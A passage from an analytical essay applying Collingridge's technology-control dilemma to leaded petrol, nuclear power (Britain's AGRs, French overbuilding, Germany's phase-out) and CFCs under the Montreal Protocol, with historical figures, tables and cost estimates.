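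| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | over 80% |

The drivers showed no effect. The garage workers had absorbed somewhat more lead than their counterparts, though none had recognisable poisoning. The experts had counted stippled cells because they indicated absorption, although LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* claims that nobody at the time understood them as a warning. The experts could not tell whether a small amount of stored lead would matter after twenty years.

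In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale. But its members stressed that they had studied only a few men, all adults, and most of them for only about two years. Longer experience, they wrote, might show that even the slight storage of lead they had observed led to poisoning or to less obvious chronic disease. They urged Congress to fund continued research.

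The inquiry lapsed, at least as a publicly funded one. According to LibreTexts, the government ignored the committee's recommendation. In Collingridge's terms, the committee made a reasonable decision on condition that someone would monitor it, but nobody independent did. Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926.

### What entrenched it

Once drivers could buy leaded petrol everywhere, manufacturers built engines that needed it, as Kettering had planned. Typical American cars of the mid-1920s compressed the fuel mixture to about a quarter of its volume, and those of the mid-1960s compressed it to about a ninth. Octane measures a fuel's resistance to knocking, and the newer engines would knock on low-octane petrol. Lead also left a coating that protected the exhaust valves, so even cars that could run on low-octane petrol might wear out faster without lead.

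Refiners also adapted to lead, which was the cheapest way to raise octane. A refiner who gave it up had to install equipment that rearranged the petrol's molecules. The equipment existed, but no refiner wanted to pay for it while competitors went on adding lead. By about 1970 American engines were burning more than 200,000 tons of lead a year, four times Aub's figure.

The harm was harder to study because of the industry's control over the research, not because of any of this. The difficulty began with a disagreement at the 1925 conference.

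### Kehoe and "normal" lead

Kehoe had gone to Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had sold leaded petrol, and collected samples from men at an employment agency who had no known exposure to lead. To his surprise, his laboratory found lead in all ten samples it analysed. He concluded that the lead found in exposed men meant little, because everybody had some. Aub disagreed. His own laboratory found no lead in the excreta of normal people, and when he analysed bones from 26 amputees in New England, only seven had stored any. Most of those seven had been exposed earlier in life. Howard Haggard of Yale accepted Kehoe's results but concluded that exposure was already widespread.

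Another of Kehoe's experiments shows how easily this kind of evidence goes wrong. He painted leaded petrol on guinea pigs and kept others as controls, but when he killed and analysed them, the controls contained just as much lead. He had housed them all in a room where the company stored returned cans of the additive, and dust had spread through the room. He admitted that this "completely" spoiled the experiment.

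Kehoe's view prevailed for about forty years. He became the Ethyl company's medical director and ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. There he developed the position that lead occurred naturally in the human body, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that adults were safe below 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. According to a table from the Oxford Lead Symposium, a writer cited him as late as 1954 for the view that the hazards of leaded petrol "were hypothetical in character".

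Kehoe's independence had been doubtful from the start. The 1925 conference listed him as the representative of a medical college, but an index filed with the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925) lists the company's letter to the conference about the hazards as "prepared by Kehoe". That year he also set out the rule that only hard facts about harm should count, not expectations, which favours whoever funds the research. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the industry's long period of voluntary self-regulation to this rule.

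### Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own equipment kept getting into his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory to get accurate readings. This made him suspect that the lead levels other people reported as "normal" included the same contamination.

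In 1965 Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. From the amounts of lead in rocks, soil and water, he estimated that Americans carried roughly a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. Four years later he and two colleagues published measurements of Greenland snow showing that lead had risen about 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. The old snow gave them a sample from before the exposure, which Kehoe had not found in Columbus.

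Patterson's results showed that the exposure was unnatural but did not prove that it made people ill. Evidence of illness came later. The Oxford Lead Symposium describes a 1979 study in which Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in schoolchildren's teeth and found more educational and psychological deficits in children with more lead. As such evidence emerged, American health authorities lowered the blood lead level they treated as safe from 60 micrograms per decilitre in 1960 to 30 by the end of the 1970s, 25 in the 1980s, 10 in the early 1990s and 5 in 2012.

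### What freed it

Lead began to leave American petrol before that argument was over, largely because of limits on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 90 per cent within a few years. They did so with the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that burns off these gases on a thin layer of platinum. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol.

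General Motors had by then sold its share of the Ethyl company, and it lowered its engines' compression so they could run on lower-octane petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered large filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. The order ended the deadlock between car makers and filling stations.

The agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the remaining petrol, this time to protect health. Ethyl and others sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976. The judges held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without proving that harm had already happened, which is close to what Aub had asked for in 1925.

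Refiners replaced the lost octane by processing the petrol further and blending in other compounds. Some of the replacements posed health risks too, since several are related to benzene, which causes cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted lead to 0.5 grams per gallon in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. It let refiners trade and save lead allowances so that those with old equipment had time to adapt. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

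### The fall in blood lead and its price

Government researchers found the effect of leaded petrol on blood lead in a survey designed for other purposes. From 1976 to 1980, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey used mobile clinics to examine a representative sample of the US population. Average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent over those four years, from around 15 micrograms per decilitre to between 9 and 10, while refiners roughly halved their use of lead. Blood lead also rose and fell with seasonal sales of leaded petrol. By 1988 to 1991, the average was below 3.

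Sceptics had grounds for caution. *Lead in petrol and levels of lead in blood* argues that no valid conclusion can be drawn from most published studies of the link between the two, because they did not sample representative people, measure exposure realistically or control for other causes. The national survey did use a representative sample, and statisticians adjusted its results for age, sex, race, income and region. It could not fully rule out other causes, because food companies were also using less lead solder in cans. However, the fall in blood lead followed the month-by-month use of leaded petrol, which is hard to attribute to changes in cans.

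The EPA used this relationship in its 1985 analysis of the last big cut. It estimated the cost with a computer model of the refining industry. The benefits it counted were savings on medical care and extra schooling for children whose blood lead would otherwise exceed 25 micrograms, savings on car repairs and fuel, less pollution from converters that lead had ruined, and fewer heart attacks, strokes and other effects of high blood pressure in adults.

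| Estimate for 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost to refiners | about 600 |
| Benefits without adult blood pressure | about 1,900 |
| Benefits with adult blood pressure | about 7,800 |

The estimated benefit from lower blood pressure made up three-quarters of the total and was based on recent research, so it was the easiest part to dispute. Without it, the rule's benefits still exceeded its costs by three to one. The agency counted only children with more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Health authorities later lowered that threshold to 5, so the agency had probably undervalued the benefit to children. The rule cost less than a cent for each gallon of petrol that Americans burned.

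### Does the case fit the dilemma?

In 1978 Collingridge co-wrote a chapter on strategies for controlling lead, and he used the additive as an example of entrenchment. He also named the Kehoe problem, which Genus and Stirling describe as the domination of a field by a few experts. In this case, by their account, it led authorities to adopt a wrong limit for safe exposure. That domination explains why the harm took so long to establish. Collingridge's remedy, to expect experts to disagree and to keep rival views alive, suits the case. The government could have paid Aub or Hamilton to continue the work in 1926, but the effective challenge came forty years later, from a geochemist.

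Leaded petrol is a counterexample to a loose reading of the dilemma. When stopping cost very little, scientists had already identified the poison, how it would reach people and why the harm would be hard to notice. The case fits Collingridge's own wording better, because he claimed only that too little is known early on "to warrant" control. In 1925 Henderson had a rough estimate of the dose, Aub admitted he was not certain, and the inquiry then found no sick drivers.

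Howard and Aub, however, heard the same evidence and drew opposite conclusions about what to do. They disagreed about who should have to prove what. If the law had treated petrol as it treated food, the doubts of 1925 might have been enough to keep lead off the market. How much knowledge warrants control is partly a political decision, and limited early knowledge was a greater obstacle to control in this case because that decision had been made in the sellers' favour.

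The late half of the dilemma also needs qualifying. As lead spread, hardly any unexposed people were left to compare with, so the evidence of harm became harder to read, as it had in Kehoe's animal room. Collingridge assumed the opposite, that a technology's harms become apparent as it spreads. Removing the lead took more than twenty years in the United States after 1973, but it was far from ruinously expensive, because old cars wore out and catalytic converters created a market for unleaded petrol. The long delay before anyone with power accepted the evidence did much more damage than the expense of acting on it.

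## Nuclear power: large units, long lead times and a late exit

Refiners could take lead out of petrol with existing equipment once regulators forced them to act. Nuclear power is hard to change for more physical reasons. A nuclear station boils water by splitting uranium atoms. Before it sells any electricity, its owners must pay for a reactor and shielding, and somebody has to plan for used fuel that stays dangerous for thousands of years. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology.

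In *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), Collingridge used nuclear power to test two theories of how governments make decisions. In the first, officials compare all the options with full information, which nobody has about a technology that will run for decades. The second is Lindblom's incrementalism, in which policy moves in small steps. Collingridge thought Lindblom's process worked in general but failed for nuclear power, which a country can't adopt in small pieces because even one station needs enriched fuel, a safety inspectorate and a plan for waste. After studying Britain, the United States and France, he concluded that such inflexible technologies were not worth developing. He was most critical of the breeder reactor, which makes plutonium fuel as it runs, and wanted research on it to stop.

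### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

In May 1965 the British government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, or AGR, for its second series of nuclear stations. The AGR, a British design that used carbon dioxide to carry heat out of the core, had beaten American water-cooled reactors in an official comparison. The minister of power, Fred Lee, said, "I am quite sure we have hit the jackpot this time". Kay's *Britain's 'great leap forward' was start of nuclear power failure* quotes him and calls the choice one of the worst commercial decisions ever made.

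The programme had all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, high capital cost and special infrastructure. The only AGR then running was a prototype of about 30 MW, but each of the two reactors at Dungeness B, the first station, was supposed to produce 600 MW, 20 times as much. Dungeness B took 20 years to complete, as Roger Williams pointed out in his lecture *UK Civil Nuclear Energy: What Lessons?* (2009). The electricity boards ordered four more AGR stations by 1970 without waiting to see how it would turn out. None of the five produced power until 1976, though the government had hoped for 8,000 MW by 1975.

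The AGR also needed its own fuel and expertise, and Britain could not share the cost of either. Williams notes that water-cooled designs make up about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity, so Britain's choice cut it off from most of the experience other countries were gaining.

Overruns were not peculiar to the AGR, as four stations of different designs show.

| Station | Expectation | Outcome |
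|---|---|---|
| Dungeness B, England (AGR) | Cheaper electricity than new coal stations | 20 years to complete |
| Shoreham, New York (water-cooled) | $75 million in 1966 | $6 billion; abandoned in 1989 without supplying any power |
| Sizewell B, England (water-cooled) | About £800 million at 1987 prices, using a 1970s estimate for such reactors | £2 billion at 1987 prices; eight years to build after a three-year inquiry |
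| Hinkley Point C, England (water-cooled) | | At least 13 years to build and £17 billion over budget |

The Shoreham figures come from Williams, the Sizewell figures from Soft Machines' blog post *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, and the Hinkley Point figures from *Why British nuclear flopped*. Atif Ansar, co-author of the work on fragile projects, told The Construction Index that nuclear stations overran their budgets by an average of 207 per cent, against about 90 per cent for large dams. At that average, a nuclear station costs about three times its budget.

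The size of Britain's mistake is open to dispute. In 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated that the AGR programme would lose the country up to £2.1 billion, or a little under £14 billion in 2021 money, compared with a programme of American-style reactors built at 1970s cost estimates. Soft Machines argues against this that the one such reactor Britain did build, Sizewell B, cost two and a half times what those estimates implied. Henderson may have been right that the AGR was a poor buy but exaggerated how much better the alternative was.

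Firms had organised themselves around nuclear power before it supplied much electricity. In 1957, after the Suez crisis interrupted oil supplies, the Cabinet trebled Britain's first nuclear programme. Ministers recognised the error within three years but corrected only part of it. By June 1960 the minister of power was telling his colleagues that ordinary fuels would be adequate for ten to fifteen years even without new nuclear stations. Cabinet papers printed alongside Williams's lecture show that he slowed the programme but kept ordering about one station a year, enough "to keep three industrial consortia employed".

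The construction record raises a difficulty for Collingridge's claim that people can judge flexibility by examining the system itself. Britain regularly built its early nuclear stations in under five years, according to *Why British nuclear flopped*. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) finds that lead times have risen in Western countries but stayed fairly short and stable in East Asia, even though a handful of multinational firms dominate the industry. It attributes part of the difference to how much power local governments have. Unit size and capital intensity come with the reactor, but lead time depends partly on the country where it is built, so people cannot judge it from the design alone.

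### The hedging circle

Long lead times force planners to forecast demand years ahead, and Collingridge thought this trapped them in what he called the hedging circle:

1. Planners expect demand for electricity to keep growing quickly.
2. A new station takes most of a decade to build, so they have to order it before they can check the forecast.
3. They regard a shortage as much worse than a surplus, so they plan for the high end of the forecast.
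4. At that level of demand, large central stations look cheaper than small ones or than saving energy.
5. Once the stations exist, each extra unit of electricity costs little to produce, and the owners look for customers.
6. Consumers buy electric heaters and appliances. Demand rises, the forecast seems correct, and the planners start again with customers who now depend on the supply.

No step requires anyone to be foolish or dishonest. Collingridge objected mainly to the third step, because planners counted the cost of a shortage of electricity and largely ignored the cost of a surplus.

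France provides the best figures. An official commission called PEON, made up of experts from government and industry, advised on reactor orders from the late 1950s to the late 1970s. Its 1973 report led to the large programme that France began the following year. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, written by French critics of the industry, sets its forecasts beside what happened, in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours):

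| Year | 1973 forecast | Actual consumption | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 195 | 181 | 8% |
| 1980 | 280 | 249 | 12% |
| 1985 | 400 | 303 | 32% |
| 2000 | 750 | 430 | 74% |

The experts assumed that electricity demand would double every ten years, which was reasonable given that consumption had risen from 72 TWh in 1960 to 140 TWh in 1970. They found the error within a few years, and by 1976 they had cut their forecast for 1985 to 365 TWh. But Electricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, went on ordering reactors into the 1980s and cancelled none. American utilities, which faced a similar slowdown, cancelled 138.

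Martin Crijns, of a nuclear energy agency in Paris, told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that "no one can really predict" future consumption. He expected a small overcapacity in the 1990s but no shortages, and considered the debate about the size of the programme a false one.

EDF also had to sell the surplus. Critics charged that it kept household prices low to persuade people to install electric heating. The company answered that its spare capacity made extra electricity cheap to supply, and that its prices ought to reflect this. Both accounts fit the fifth step. So many French homes now have electric heating that demand jumps in cold weather, and the country needs more capacity than it otherwise would.

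The sixth step fits much less well. French consumers used far less than 750 TWh in 2000, so the 1973 forecast could not have looked like a success. The hedging circle explains France's overbuilding better than it explains demand. Forecasters can also overestimate demand where no state company needs to sell its reactors' output. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* compares several models from the early 1970s that drastically overestimated American energy use in 2000 because they did not account for the oil shocks later in the decade and the efficiency measures that followed.

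French planners hedged against a uranium shortage too. Uranium rose from about $25 a pound in 1973 to over $110 in 1977, both in 2007 dollars. That year the government launched Superphénix, a large breeder reactor that would use uranium more sparingly. By 1980 the price had fallen to $40, and it was below $20 for most of the 1990s, according to Global Chance. The government announced the closure of Superphénix in 1997.

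France's ordinary reactors have turned out better than the forecasts made for them. They emit almost no carbon dioxide, a benefit hardly anyone was counting in 1973, and France's electricity is much cleaner than that of countries that stayed with coal. Soft Machines makes a similar point about the AGRs, which in 2019 produced about as much electricity as all of Britain's wind turbines. Collingridge could rightly call this luck, because the planners had not chosen reactors for their low emissions. But if nobody can list all the outcomes of a large commitment, as he argued, some of the unlisted ones may be good.

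### Parson's contrary reading

Of the dangers of nuclear power, people in the 1970s feared accidents most, and Parson thinks the record on accidents contradicts Collingridge. He agrees that engineers understood reactor accidents poorly. A serious accident comes from several failures interacting, which is hard to calculate in advance, and it is so rare that most operators never see one. Yet he considers nuclear safety one of the successes of the past forty years, because the risk was still easy to control.

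He gives several reasons. Designers can add layers of protection so that one failure does not cause another. The danger is concentrated in a fairly small number of sites with competent operators, where inspectors can watch closely and lessons from one site can reach the others. Because everybody dreads a meltdown, no serious political group opposes strict control. Alice Hamilton's objection to leaded petrol, that nobody can supervise a whole country like a factory, does not apply to reactors, which can be supervised that way.

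Parson supports this by comparing death tolls. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. At Fukushima in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami disabled several reactors in 2011, he estimates about zero deaths from radiation and roughly 50 from the evacuation. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and he expects some 4,000 of those exposed to die early of cancer. He cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, down from 23,600 in 2004.

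Other counts differ, sometimes by a lot. For early deaths at Chernobyl, Soft Machines gives 28 and Williams gives 47, apparently because the higher figure includes emergency workers who died in later years. Projections of eventual deaths are far higher. In 2006 the World Health Organization projected about 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure and about 5,000 more in a wider population of five million. The International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 across Europe. All these projections assume that very small doses spread over very many people cause some deaths, which nobody can confirm by observation. At Fukushima, Japanese officials later linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to hardships after the disaster, mostly the long evacuation. In 2018 the government attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation.

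The higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll weaken one of Parson's comparisons. He says that if the United States replaced its coal stations with Chernobyl-style reactors and had three such disasters a year, it would still save thousands of lives. On his own figures, the saving would be about 1,100 lives a year compared with 2010. If one Chernobyl kills 9,000 people, three a year would be twice as deadly as coal. His broader point still holds, because the world has had only one Chernobyl, while coal kills people every year.

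Parson admits that a few decades without many deaths cannot prove that the risk of a rare disaster is low. He also says the industry has not applied similar precautions everywhere. Countries including the United States still lack a sound solution for their most radioactive waste, and someone might divert nuclear materials to make weapons. He regards these as the most serious remaining risks, and neither shows up in a count of accident deaths.

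He also allows that reactors may contain more precaution than they would need if people understood the risks perfectly, and that some of it may be too expensive. Parson and Collingridge therefore seem to be describing two effects of the same safety systems, which make a reactor less likely to fail but also bigger, more expensive and slower to build. Williams observed that nuclear engineers, unlike most others, cannot rely mainly on learning from their mistakes. Collingridge wanted that kind of learning, but nuclear engineers gave up some corrigibility to avoid errors that nobody could correct.

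### Germany leaves, returns and leaves again

The late half of the dilemma predicts that a country will find it slow and expensive to abandon such a technology. Germany set out to abandon nuclear power. In 2010 its 17 working reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity.

Ten years earlier, in 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. Each reactor received an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, and would close once it used this up. Companies could transfer allowances from old reactors to newer ones. The agreement became law in 2002. Owners accepted the phase-out without compensation because they had time to earn back their investment.

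In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the exit in principle but extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors off the grid. That summer parliament withdrew the right of eight reactors to operate and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas supplies fell, the government let the final three, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, run until 15 April 2023.

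Germany's 2011 exit law, unlike the 2002 law, led to compensation payments. The constitutional court upheld the exit in 2016 but ruled that the state owed companies some compensation for electricity allowances they could no longer use and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, largely because it had changed its policy twice within a year, first granting the extension and then reversing it. More than half of the money was for the Swedish company Vattenfall, which dropped an international claim for a larger sum.

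### What the exit cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal-fired generation and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the social cost at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of this was the value of lives lost to air pollution, an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*, 2020). These figures imply a value of nearly $8 million per death, and a different value would change the total.

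In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Both versions attribute most of the cost to air pollution. Such figures depend on estimating how power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* does this by using machine learning to find patterns in hourly data on power plant operations, then using those patterns to estimate the effect of the closures.

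German wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank over the following decade, so defenders of the exit can argue that renewables replaced the reactors. But the same wind and solar farms could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running, and the economists' comparison depends on that. The comparison would fail only if Germany would have built fewer of these farms without the exit. That is possible, because the political case for renewables in Germany depended heavily on the promise to give up nuclear power, and data on power stations cannot settle the question.

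The effect on the climate is also uncertain. German reactors produced about 41 TWh less in 2012 than in 2010. If German coal had filled the whole gap, it would have released roughly 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 4 per cent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Imports and renewables filled part of it, so the real figure was lower. The European Union also caps total emissions from power stations, so extra German emissions may have reduced emissions elsewhere, though the cap does not protect people living downwind of coal stations from air pollution.

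The benefit to weigh against these costs is a lower risk of accidents. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the benefits to exceed the costs. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an accident would cost €300 billion, well above Japan's official estimate for Fukushima. If closing the reactors cost €3 billion a year, the low estimate, it was worthwhile only if it removed a yearly accident risk of at least 1 in 100. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for some 14,000 reactor-years, with four uncontained failures if each of the three melted reactors at Fukushima counts separately. For ten reactors, that is about 1 in 350 a year. To justify the closures, the German public would have had to think its reactors more than three times as dangerous as the world average. Collingridge would distrust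 any such probability, and Fukushima gave people a reason to distrust the industry's own, but a modest error would not change the result.

*US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that the exit raised electricity prices, so most producers earned more and consumers paid for it. This may help explain why the late exit met less resistance than Collingridge's account of entrenched interests would suggest. The firms that lost reactors went to court, but many others in the industry had no reason to object.

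### Did Germany correct a mistake?

Germany reversed its nuclear policy three times in eleven years, starting with the agreement of 2000, which ended decades of official support. This could suggest that the policy was easy to correct. Parliament could extend or shorten a reactor's life within months, and in March 2011 operators shut reactors down within days.

But corrigibility means finding a mistake and correcting it, and it is hard to say what mistake the Germans found in 2011. They learned little about reactors in Bavaria from the earthquake and tsunami. The country's Reactor Safety Commission reviewed the plants that spring and found them fairly robust, while an ethics commission appointed by the government recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The change can be defended as a correction because the Fukushima accident, in a rich and technically competent country, showed that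 experts could misjudge what a reactor had to withstand. Collingridge also allowed that values can turn out to be wrong, and some Germans, including Merkel, said the accident had changed how they weighed a small chance of disaster. The other reversals seem to owe more to changes of government than to the discovery of mistakes.

Changing the law also became less useful as reactors closed. In 2010 the government could extend the lives of 17 reactors. By the winter of 2022, when gas was scarce, it had three left, and they ran for only three and a half months past their closing date, on the fuel they already had. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, the early closures of 2011 were a costly mistake, but their first estimate appeared in 2019, when most of the reactors had closed or were about to close.

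The late half of the dilemma therefore fits Germany in a way Collingridge did not emphasise. The exit took 23 years from the first agreement to the last closure, but the compensation came to less than the lowest estimate of what the early closures cost society in a single year. The larger costs came from burning coal instead, and from the decision to leave, which became as hard to correct as the decision to build.

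## CFCs: a treaty written to be revised

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley led the General Motors team that developed them as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerants were flammable, corrosive and poisonous, sometimes fatally, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. In 1930 Midgley breathed in some of the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show a meeting of chemists that the gas was safe.

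By 1938 Freon, the best-known brand of CFC, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market. DuPont then found that it also worked as a propellant, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC aerosol cans had reached 2.3 billion. Manufacturers also used CFCs to blow plastic foam and clean electronic circuits.

### A harm nobody could have looked for

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what eventually happens to this gas:

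1. CFCs barely dissolve in rain and react with almost nothing, and the sunlight that reaches the ground passes through them. Since nothing near the ground destroys them, they drift upwards.
2. In the stratosphere, at heights of about 20 to 40 kilometres, they meet harsher ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
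4. The product reacts with a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two reactions turn ozone into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine free to react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone in the stratosphere blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

Molina and Rowland calculated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. The air then contained about five years' worth of production. If emissions stayed constant, the gas would build up until yearly losses matched yearly emissions. The air would then hold 40 to 150 years' worth, roughly 10 to 30 times as much as it did at the time. They also warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after emissions stopped, because the gas takes years to rise to the stratosphere.

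Nobody could have foreseen in 1930 that CFCs would threaten the ozone layer. That year the mathematician Sydney Chapman published the first explanation of how sunlight forms the layer, and his theory involved only oxygen. Chemists did not establish until about 1970 that traces of another gas could destroy ozone by reacting repeatedly, and they were thinking of nitrogen oxides. Nobody in 1930 could have detected CFCs in the open air either. James Lovelock first did so in 1971, with a detector he had invented in the 1950s, and he thought the gas would be a harmless way to trace air movement. Midgley tested for the dangers he knew about. The gas passed because it hardly reacted with anything, which is also why it survived long enough to reach the stratosphere.

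The warning about leaded petrol came within two years of the first sale, but the warning about CFCs took more than forty. Extra caution in 1930 would not have helped, because nobody would have known what to be cautious about. Adopting CFCs was therefore a decision under ignorance in the strict sense, and it fits the prediction side of the dilemma much better than the car or leaded petrol does.

### Acting on a calculation

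Molina and Rowland had no measurements of ozone loss, and CFC makers disputed their theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that when scientists identify a new mechanism of harm, honest scientific doubt inevitably gets mixed up with the arguments of firms that stand to lose money.

Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. The bans cost manufacturers little because they could switch to butane, hand pumps or roll-on sticks. But the bans did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents, and as these uses grew, world production began rising again in the early 1980s.

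The forecasts kept changing too. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its software had flagged them as suspect and scientists were still checking them. Clouds that form in the extreme cold over Antarctica turned out to be the cause, because reactions on the cloud particles make chlorine far more destructive. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had acknowledged that their calculations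 covered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew essentially nothing about chlorine's reactions with particles.

On 16 September 1987, governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Researchers were flying instruments into the ozone hole that same month, and they announced their evidence implicating chlorine only after the signing. The negotiators were in the middle period that Croy described, with a strong theory and an alarming observation but no proof yet that the theory explained the observation.

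### From a half cut to zero

Under the 1987 terms, richer countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. By the 1974 calculations, this was not enough. World production in 1986 was fairly close to the 1972 level, so halving it would still have let concentrations climb to between 5 and 15 times those of the early 1970s. In 1988 an international panel found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and governments tightened the schedule twice in the next five years.

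| Agreed at | Limit for richer countries, as a share of 1986 levels | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | September 1993 |

Richer countries had to stop making CFCs in 1996, apart from some exempted production. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles the same year, although the warning about lead came 49 years before the one about CFCs.

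### How the revisions work

The protocol requires its members to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its cost. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the scientific report, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, who know which replacements work.

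Governments can then act on the reports by adjusting the treaty instead of amending it. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, which can take years. An adjustment changes the amounts and dates for substances already on the treaty's list, and it works like this:

1. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting.
2. The members try to agree by consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
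3. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the formal notice. No country has to ratify it.

The members have reached consensus every time so far. The London changes took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen changes took ten months, going by the date in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The procedure reduces t₂, the time it takes to correct a mistake, in the formula for the cost of a mistake, although factories still need time to convert.

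The voting rule resembles the shared vetoes that Collingridge recommended, and either group of countries could use it to block a correction.

Exemptions for essential uses made early deadlines easier to accept. The ban on CFCs does not apply to production for uses that the treaty's members agree are essential. The best-known example was asthma inhalers, because patients depended on them and drug companies needed years to test new propellants. Without the exemption, governments would have had to delay the whole phase-out until CFC-free inhalers were ready or leave some patients without medicine.

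Other provisions lowered the control cost. Countries could transfer production allowances to one another as long as the total stayed under the limit, much as American refiners traded lead allowances. Recycled gas did not count as production, so old refrigerators could keep running until they wore out.

Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund helped pay for converting their factories. Restrictions on trade with non-members also made it expensive to stay out. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus'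 *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). This may be a misprint of $965 million, since it has the same digits in a different order. If the figure is correct, governments have cut the fund by more than a quarter.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

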